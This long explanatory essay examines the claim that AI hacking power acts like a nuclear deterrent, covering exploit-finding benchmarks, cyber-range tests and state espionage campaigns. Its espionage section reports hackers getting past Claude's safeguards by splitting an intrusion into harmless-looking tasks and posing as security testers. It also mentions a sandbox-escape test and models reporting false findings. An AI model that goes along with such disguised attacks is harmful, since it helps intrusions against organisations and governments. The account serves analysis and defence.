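# Sovereign AI, military cyber operations and deterrence between states

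## The argument that AI hacking power will work like a nuclear deterrent

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can, to a stated degree, build, run or control without another state's permission. Governments want it partly for economic reasons. In 2025 and 2026 a military reason also became prominent, because the best AI models had become very good at breaking into computers. Some officials and analysts now believe that such a model gives a state a means, comparable to the nuclear bomb, of deterring attacks and getting its way with other states.

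Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons come in many sizes. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that this analogy has "won out" over dozens of others, electricity and contact with extraterrestrials among them, and much of the talk she describes concerns catastrophic risk or a race for AI in general. The version about hacking and the power of states is narrower. Its parts come from different people, who do not all accept one another's, and assembled they make six premises:

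1. Advanced AI finds and exploits vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware) at a scale people cannot match.
2. A state can use this to disrupt another state's command, communication and transport systems.
3. The threat of doing so deters or coerces other states as nuclear weapons do.
4. States will therefore hide their strongest AI.
5. A state without its own AI depends on the states that have it.
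6. States will compete for the bargaining power this gives.

Premise 5 could be true even if premise 3 is false. If hacking cannot disrupt anything that matters, the threat in premise 3 is empty, but a country may depend on foreign AI for its hospitals and cyber defence even if no hacking threat ever deters anybody. A supplier that can cut off its customers also has bargaining power without attacking them. The nuclear comparison depends on premise 3, because premises 5 and 6 could apply equally to oil.

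### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though newer models soon overtake it. Developers usually keep such a model on computers they control and let customers send it requests, so they can also stop serving a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run it if they have enough computing power. The developer cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded.

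A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do things with a system that its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know about it and so cannot fix it or warn users. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch, a repair that stops the exploit from working on every machine where it is installed.

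A cyber operation is a planned entry into computer networks to spy, prepare access, or disrupt. It happens in stages. The intruders first study the network and the people who use it. They then break in, which may take an exploit or just a stolen password. Once inside, they look for administrator credentials that give them access to more systems, and they install a backdoor so that they can return. Only then do they copy files or shut systems down. An intruder who has found one software flaw therefore still has most of the work to do.

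Premise 2 concerns what such an intruder might reach. Command and control means the people, networks and procedures that commanders use to receive information and give orders. Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment, such as traffic lights.

Deterrence aims to prevent an act. A shop that prosecutes every shoplifter practises deterrence by punishment, because it threatens thieves with penalties afterwards. A shop that keeps its razors in a locked cabinet practises deterrence by denial, because fewer people try to steal when they are unlikely to succeed. Compellence uses threats to make someone do something or stop doing it, as when a landlord tells a tenant to pay the arrears by Friday or leave.

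Nuclear deterrence works mostly by threatening punishment, and it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker that cannot stop all the surviving missiles faces devastating losses, so even a surprise attack ends in mutual assured destruction. For a hacking tool to deter "as nuclear weapons do", as premise 3 puts it, it would have to threaten damage that no government could accept, and the threat would have to remain usable after the enemy struck first.

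### Who makes the comparison

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-days. Nine days later, in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, Naveen Krishnan (2026) called it the company's "nuclear moment". Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, does not claim "destructive equivalence", since no zero-day exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. His comparison is partly about control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps a history of the atomic bomb on the company's coffee tables as a warning about scientists who could not govern what they had made, and Krishnan thinks the same may be true of Mythos and its makers.

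Krishnan also argues that a state with the bomb could coerce others in ways that had once required defeating them in battle. This is roughly premise 3, but he thinks Mythos promises coercive power to "nearly anyone", which is awkward for believers in sovereign AI. Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programmes and uncontrolled actors would match the model within six to 18 months, and Krishnan regards even the upper figure as optimistic. He suspects that the central danger lies outside governments. The criminals who attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021 were experienced operators with a stolen password and an elaborate system for collecting the ransom, and he expects a motivated amateur with a Mythos-class model to achieve the same result faster.

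Under the American doctrine of persistent engagement, US hackers keep entering rivals' networks to balance the rivals' entries into American ones. The doctrine assumes that the opponents are states. Krishnan thinks Mythos makes that assumption invalid, and he concludes that the model "calls into question all prior cyber deterrence logic". His conclusion can be read as a claim that AI supplies a new deterrent, but it sounds at least as much like a claim that AI destroys the old one.

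John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, made the comparison more bluntly on 30 June 2026, at a summit in Washington run by Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to the agency's text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said he had discussed frontier models with many of the president's national security and economic advisers, and that it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reported the same phrase, and a story by the news agency AFP, published in Digital Journal as *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026), reported it with the words in a slightly different order.

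Ratcliffe did not explain the comparison, which he made between a remark that AI raises the stakes in competition with adversaries and a promise to get good tools to CIA officers. He came closest to premise 2 earlier in the speech, while discussing the reorganisation of the agency's cyber units. He warned that even a country with the strongest conventional forces in the world has to protect its command-and-control systems, or "you may find your adversaries in charge". That warning was about hacking in general and did not mention AI. The speech is good evidence that a senior official finds the comparison natural, but hardly any evidence that it is right.

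Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces, holds that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will be based on AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*).

The dependence described in premise 5 is the most widely accepted part of the argument, and people can accept it without believing in AI deterrence. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of the Russian bank Sberbank, told Reuters in an interview published by The Kathmandu Post (2025) that a "new 'nuclear club' is emerging globally", made up of countries with their own national language models. He counted seven countries with home-grown AI, including Russia. In June 2026, Europeans saw a risk of relying on another country's models. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) recount in a post for nuclear disarmament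 scholars that on 2 June Anthropic gave organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Later that month, the company withdrew their access. DW reported that the US government had ordered it, on national security grounds, to deny its top models to all foreign users.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions that match premise 5 almost word for word. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, argued that if a nation depends on others for its technology, they can unplug it overnight. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, called the most capable models the "fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses" in warfare. The EU's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Mythos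 and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, warns that without computing power, models and data infrastructure, Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of frontier systems.

The Pentagon takes competition in AI as given. A memorandum that the US defence secretary signed in January 2026 uses the phrase "In the AI arms race" in a sentence about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo presents the race as a settled condition without arguing for it. She adds that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is ahead, so the figures come from those who profit from them. Her caution also applies to some of the comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Palantir sells military AI and Sberbank is turning itself into an AI conglomerate, though their claims may still be right.

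Neither Krishnan nor Ratcliffe makes the prediction in premise 4, that states will hide their strongest models. Krishnan does observe that earlier hacking tools of this power came from inside "classified compartments", and he gives the standard example of such tools getting out. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Attackers then used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which by his figure caused ten billion dollars of damage. Mythos, by contrast, came out of a commercial product plan. Expecting governments to treat AI as they treated those earlier tools is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

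### One comparison, several conclusions

People who agree that AI resembles the bomb disagree about what to do next, largely because they remember different parts of the bomb's history.

Some who compare AI to nuclear weapons have in mind the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the first atomic bomb. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to the US Congress that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Ratcliffe similarly wants the CIA to move fast and take risks, with one cyber unit for attack and another for defence. Palantir concludes that American technology companies must build AI weapons and not give in to protesters.

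Others draw on the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Gibbons describes proposals to borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or create an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about the balance of power between states, but they also fear that capable AI hackers will proliferate and make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Building more of them in more countries would do little to prevent that. Krishnan discusses coercion but proposes nothing coercive. He wants a single senior US official to have authority over the agencies involved, and a system for infrastructure operators, government and AI companies to share vulnerabilities in real time, beginning with a pilot in the most dangerous sectors.

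Another option is a middle course modelled on countries that could build a nuclear bomb quickly but have chosen not to. An essay in Lawfare recommends "AI latency" for Europe, meaning that it would have enough talent, industry and institutions to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis, perhaps from open-weight models, without competing at the frontier. Vedyakhin, by contrast, wants two or three original Russian models and rules out retrained foreign ones.

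Some writers who use nuclear language about AI doubt that it brings lasting power. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous but argues that no advantage in technological competition lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find something better. A separate Lawfare essay on artificial general intelligence argues that attention should go to the nuclear weapons that already exist. According to the essay, whoever builds such AI first will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and if the AI undermines deterrence, everyone will be in danger, including whoever built it.

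Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful up to a point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide nearly alone to release a model, with major consequences. Unlike a launch, though, a release causes harm indirectly and later, when people misuse the model. She also quotes two experts who say nothing in the nuclear world compares to selling such a capability to the public. She wants the US government to have time to work out a response.

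### The trouble with secrecy

Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. A threat deters only people who have heard it and believe it, but an exploit works only while the target doesn't know about the flaw. If a government wants to prove that it can black out a rival's railway signals, the most convincing proof is to name the flaw, but then the rival's engineers know what to repair.

Nuclear forces also use concealment. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, explains that concealment has always been cheaper than armour and in many ways protects better, since a weapon the enemy can't find doesn't need hardening. A missile submarine hides its position, but the enemy knows it exists and has a good idea of what its missiles would do to a city. Advertising these facts strengthens the threat without making the submarine easier to find. With an exploit, the information that would persuade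 a rival of the threat would also let the rival block it.

A state can partly get around this by advertising its general ability while keeping the particular flaws secret. The Mythos announcement had something of that effect, although Anthropic was threatening no one. The world learned that the model could find thousands of zero-days, and fewer than one per cent of them had patches when Krishnan wrote. A rival then knows that something could break, but not what. But the state has to show its model, or at least its results, which is the opposite of premise 4. Doing so also gives the rival a reason to search its own software with whatever AI it has. Vague threats also invite doubt, because a government told only that it could be hurt somewhere has to guess whether the target is its air-defence network or a ministry's website, and it may well assume the less serious one.

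Hiding the model makes sense for other purposes. A state that wants to steal secrets for years, or to blind an enemy in the first hour of a war, benefits from surprise. But it cannot bargain with a capability that the other side doesn't know about. Withholding access to AI avoids this problem. When the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026, every affected government knew what it had lost and who had taken it away, and the United States did not have to reveal any exploits.

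## How AI models find and exploit software weaknesses

Premise 1, that AI finds and exploits vulnerabilities at a scale people cannot match, is the easiest of the six to test, because testers can give a model a program or network to attack and observe the result. AI companies and governments ran many such tests in 2026. By December, the best models could break into a simulated company network that experts had spent months securing, although nobody was defending it during the attack.

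### From reading code to breaking in

A language model on its own only writes text. To attack software, it needs a computer on which it can open files and run programs, and a loop that feeds the results back so it can choose the next step. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). The model read the code and guessed where a flaw might be, perhaps a place where the program accepts more data than it has room for. It then ran the program and tried to trigger the error. If the guess was wrong, it tried another. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with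 steps to reproduce it.

The method depends on being able to check the model's guesses. Language models sometimes make things up, and an engineer who had to pick ten real flaws out of a thousand invented ones would gain little. The team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, because a standard tool can separate real errors of this kind from imaginary ones. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one was genuine. Mythos Preview also found many flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, but these were much harder for the researchers to confirm.

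AI models have an advantage over older automated tools because they can read a program's code. Fuzzers, the most successful of the older tools, feed a program millions of random inputs and check whether it crashes. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, even though engineers have fuzzed it about as thoroughly as any program in the world. The flaw appears only when someone cuts a single video frame into tens of thousands of pieces. Real videos use a handful, so a random file is very unlikely to trigger the flaw, but a careful reader of the code can work out that it exists. The flaw is minor, and Anthropic thinks it would be hard to use for anything beyond crashing the program.

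Turning a crash into control of a machine is a separate, harder task. Modern systems have several defences, so an exploit often has to combine flaws, such as one that reveals where something sits in memory and another that changes it. Mythos Preview did this nearly a dozen times with the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system, chaining up to four flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. It also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not get past Linux's layered defences to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to stay important.

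After getting into one machine, an agent repeats the same cycle across the network. It looks for other machines it can reach, guesses which are weak, tries to break into those, and uses any access it gains to go further. A reused password or an outdated program may be enough, so the agent often doesn't need a clever exploit.

### What Mythos Preview did

In the best-known result, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request. It scanned hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel over several hours. Anyone on the internet could have used the exploit to take complete control of a server running the affected file-sharing feature, without logging in. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with people guiding it.

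Anthropic tested how often Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that Firefox's makers had already repaired. According to its technical account of the model, Anthropic collected 50 kinds of crash from version 147 of the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs inside web pages. The model got five attempts starting from each kind, 250 in all. To succeed fully, it had to run its own code and copy a secret file. Mythos Preview did this 181 times, or 72.4%. Opus 4.6 had done it twice in several hundred attempts.

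The 72.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of known flaws that the model could exploit. Almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, and across both versions of the test it used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The figure therefore measures how reliably the model can recognise a promising flaw and turn it into an exploit. Breaking into a computer through a browser takes more, but Anthropic's researchers and the model did this together, producing a web page that gives an attacker control of a visitor's machine.

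Carlini and colleagues' report also describes tests on a wider range of flaws. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The researchers also ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never exceeded it. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

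Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find or exploit software weaknesses. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This matters for competition between states because a government or company that trains a model to program well enough should expect it to be capable of hacking too, even if that was not the aim.

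Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, which it launched on the day of the announcement. The aim was to let them start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not describe them. For some, it instead published a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code computed from the report), which it can later use to prove that it had the report in April.

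A government could likewise publish the fingerprint of a file describing a software flaw to support a threat without revealing the flaw, but this would do little to make the threat credible. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, a fingerprint doesn't prove anything about the contents of a file, which could be empty. Only publishing the file would show what it contains.

### Why running many copies changes the economics

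People who can find serious flaws in well-tested software are rare and take years to train. Once a model can do this, its owner can run as many copies of it as they are willing to buy computing power for.

Anthropic had the model rank the files in each project from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the most promising. Another copy read the finished reports and threw out the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the fairer figure is the cost of the whole search, a few hundred dollars per finding, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

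Attackers also need less expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning. This partly supports Krishnan's worry about motivated amateurs, although the engineers worked at the company that built the model.

An unreliable model is also useful when copies of it are cheap to run. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice it will usually be lower, because copies of a model tend to try the same approaches. In the Firefox test, for example, run after run settled on the same two bugs. On a live network, each failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

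AI models are reducing the work of finding weaknesses faster than the work people must do to check and fix them. Anthropic hired security contractors to check its model's reports before sending them out. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed, and the company was already considering whether it would have to relax human review because thousands more were waiting. Attackers have less need to check because one working exploit is enough, but the people responsible for the software have to deal with every serious report.

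### Whole networks

A cyber operation takes more than an exploit for one program. Researchers test the other steps on cyber ranges, which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, defines as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into chains of attack. AISI's main corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

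*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how well AI models could attack a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model at the start of that period, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy and fairly easy to detect.

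The finding that no model could finish was out of date within weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the corporate range, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial machinery. In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A model could now carry out a simulated attack on industrial equipment from start to finish, which is directly relevant to premise 2.

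All of these were closed models, which their developers can withdraw. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed it together, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. It never achieved full code execution, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark and found a similar gap between generations. All of them could trigger the flaws, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress in building exploits inside the engine's protective barrier.

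Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step network than these scores would suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski put its average progress at 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A model that writes exploits poorly can evidently still take over a badly run network, where old software and reused passwords make attacks much easier. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

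### The models of autumn 2026

By then developers had trouble making tests that were hard enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored so close to the maximum on the benchmarks first used to compare them that the scores hid a large difference in how well they built exploits. ExploitBench, one of the newer tests that revealed the difference, also became too easy when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to the company's figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

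The model may have scored lower on the newer flaws because they are harder, or because its training data included descriptions of the older ones. Carlini and colleagues saw this kind of recall a few times, when Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs while exploiting known Linux flaws. Either way, 39% on recent flaws in a heavily defended program is a high score, and it is probably a better guide than the 100% on older flaws to how the model would perform on software it has not seen discussed.

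Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its scheme for grading dangerous abilities. The security company Irregular then tested the model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

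The most informative result came on 1 December, from a range called Zero Energy that AISI had built with the NCSC's help. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route in, and security reviewers had checked its design. Earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses planted for the attacker to find, so a sceptic could say that the models were solving puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy and that AISI expected it to withstand attack for some time.

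GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. AISI concludes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models found attack paths it had not intentionally created. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In March, £65 had paid for a little over half of an attack on a much weaker network. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, which made the network somewhat easier to enter than its builders intended.

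KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. The result also weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's argument, made earlier in the year, that AI scales up the exploitation of existing gaps but does not yet create access where an organisation looks after its security properly. Two models got into Zero Energy even though its designers had looked after its security.

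### Conditions the tests leave out

No security team was monitoring Zero Energy. The Last Ones also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. On a real network, an analyst who notices an intruder can disconnect machines and change passwords, which may stop an attack in its first hour that would otherwise have succeeded in five. AISI wrote in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Until it publishes results from those, there is little evidence that models can beat a defended network.

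Stealth matters even more to states than to criminals. A gang that wants a ransom will eventually announce itself, but a government preparing to disrupt a rival's railways in a crisis may have to keep its access secret for years. The NCSC's remark about noisy models dates from March and describes much weaker models. Later models may well be quieter, but the published results measure whether a model reaches its goal, not whether it would be detected.

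Unfamiliar systems are another difficulty. Anthropic mostly tested the model on open-source software. The model could also handle commercial programs without their source code by reconstructing a plausible version of it, but the researchers had copies of those programs. A rival's air-defence software is not publicly available. An attacker might steal a copy or study its commercial components, which are common in military systems, but that takes extra work and may require a spy.

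Isolation is harder to overcome. An agent cannot reach a network with no outside connection until a person or an infected device carries something in. Even then, a frontier model runs on powerful computers elsewhere. An agent inside the network would have to keep a connection to those computers, which isolation is meant to prevent, or rely on a much smaller model that fits on the machines it finds. Outside testers also asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and Anthropic reports that it found no new way out. That test took place in the spring, and newer models might do better.

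AISI tested the OpenAI models with their safeguards off, so the Zero Energy result does not show what a customer could do with the public version. The tests are more relevant to a government that controls a model, because it can run the model without safeguards.

Real networks can also be easier to break into than simulated ones. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

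## How states use AI in cyber operations, from espionage to disruption

Governments break into foreign networks to spy, to prepare for conflict, or to commit sabotage. Spies copy files and leave everything running so that nobody notices. Military planners may want to keep access in case of a crisis. Saboteurs try to stop the network, or the machines attached to it, from working. Premise 2, that AI lets a state disrupt another state's command, communication and transport systems, is about sabotage, but nearly all the published evidence of states using AI concerns spying.

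### Spying with agents

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. The operators also told the model they worked for security firms testing clients' defences.

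Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The model mapped the target's systems, found a flaw and wrote an exploit. The person read its report and approved the attack, and the model then broke in and explored the network. People made the decisions that could have got the group caught, including when the model could use stolen passwords to go further and which files it should take.

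Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The model often reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The hacking tools were mostly free, standard ones, and the analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought the novelty lay in how the group coordinated them and in the volume of attacks. Anthropic could see this activity and ban the hackers' accounts as it found them because they were using its service rather than running a model on their own computers.

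In July 2026 hackers used AI agents against the government of Taiwan. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found an online archive of about 1,400 files that the hackers had used to run the operation. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that a system of up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records. When the defences blocked one approach, the agents looked for another. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes "learning cycles" in which they searched vulnerability databases and published security research for techniques that suited the systems they were targeting. They also scanned the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, which is still far from gaining access to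 a company's control systems.

Accounts differ on how independent the agents were. Liu reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. In Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry describes a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Dream calls the attack near-autonomous and adds that people have to adjust such a system carefully when building it, so human expertise went mainly into the preparation. State responsibility is also unproven. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Experts suspect a link to China, partly because the hackers' files contained simplified Chinese, but a private group could also have written those files.

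TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group, Grimfengxi, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to write exploit code. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Slime22, got Claude Code to move through the network of a Taiwanese technology company by posing as an engineer running a security test.

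TeamT5 reported a doubling but did not publish the underlying counts, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more. China was also scanning foreign networks on an industrial scale before it had AI agents. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a scanning platform that a Chinese contractor ran from May 2018 until June 2026 for clients including the Ministry of State Security and the army.

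The hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and has weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, which it thinks is too expensive for them. Experienced hackers evidently gain a lot from a mediocre model, so having the best one may matter less for everyday spying than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team identified malware used by Russia's military intelligence service that sends requests to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through the American platform Hugging Face. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen writes the commands for exploring each infected computer and selects the documents to steal. The paper also describes a nine-month Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam, in which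 the hackers used Claude at almost every stage.

AI agents can be useful for espionage even when they are unreliable. GTG-1002 could fail against most of its 30 targets and still obtain secrets. As Bahrami and colleagues point out, the hackers who stole US government personnel files in 2015 needed to succeed only once, and they did not have to do it on a particular day. An air force that wants to disable an enemy's radar at a specific time has much less room for error.

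### What American agencies are doing

The United States publishes little about its own hacking. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Paganini (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model to the agency's needs.

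TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a more cautious version of the same story. The NSA first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had begun exploring offensive uses. Neither account identifies an operation in which the agency used the model. Still, the agency evidently wanted Mythos badly, since it turned to the model only months after the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off as a supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

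Official US interest in AI for cyber operations has grown quickly. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" for fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The budget documents describe the work in mostly defensive terms, such as processing data, spotting malicious activity and responding faster than people can, so the increase does not prove that AI now runs American attacks. The work was also scattered across the command when Matishak wrote, and one official told him that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing.

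The US Army's cyber command set up a task force in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or network analyst. By October, it had planned a complete defensive team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). People train the agents on an isolated system, check their work and retrain them before letting them do more on the Army's real network. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that none had strayed yet. This gradual approach is sensible because a mistake could bring down the Army's own network.

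In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly and from several suppliers, and to build high-security computing centres to run future ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It also bars companies from disabling or altering an AI system that the armed forces depend on without prior approval. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that the memorandum asks officials to find uses for AI in intelligence analysis and in detecting cyber threats, and to help companies prevent foreign states from stealing their models. These measures prepare agencies to use frontier models for many purposes, but they are not evidence that the agencies can carry out disruptive attacks such as stopping another country's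 trains.

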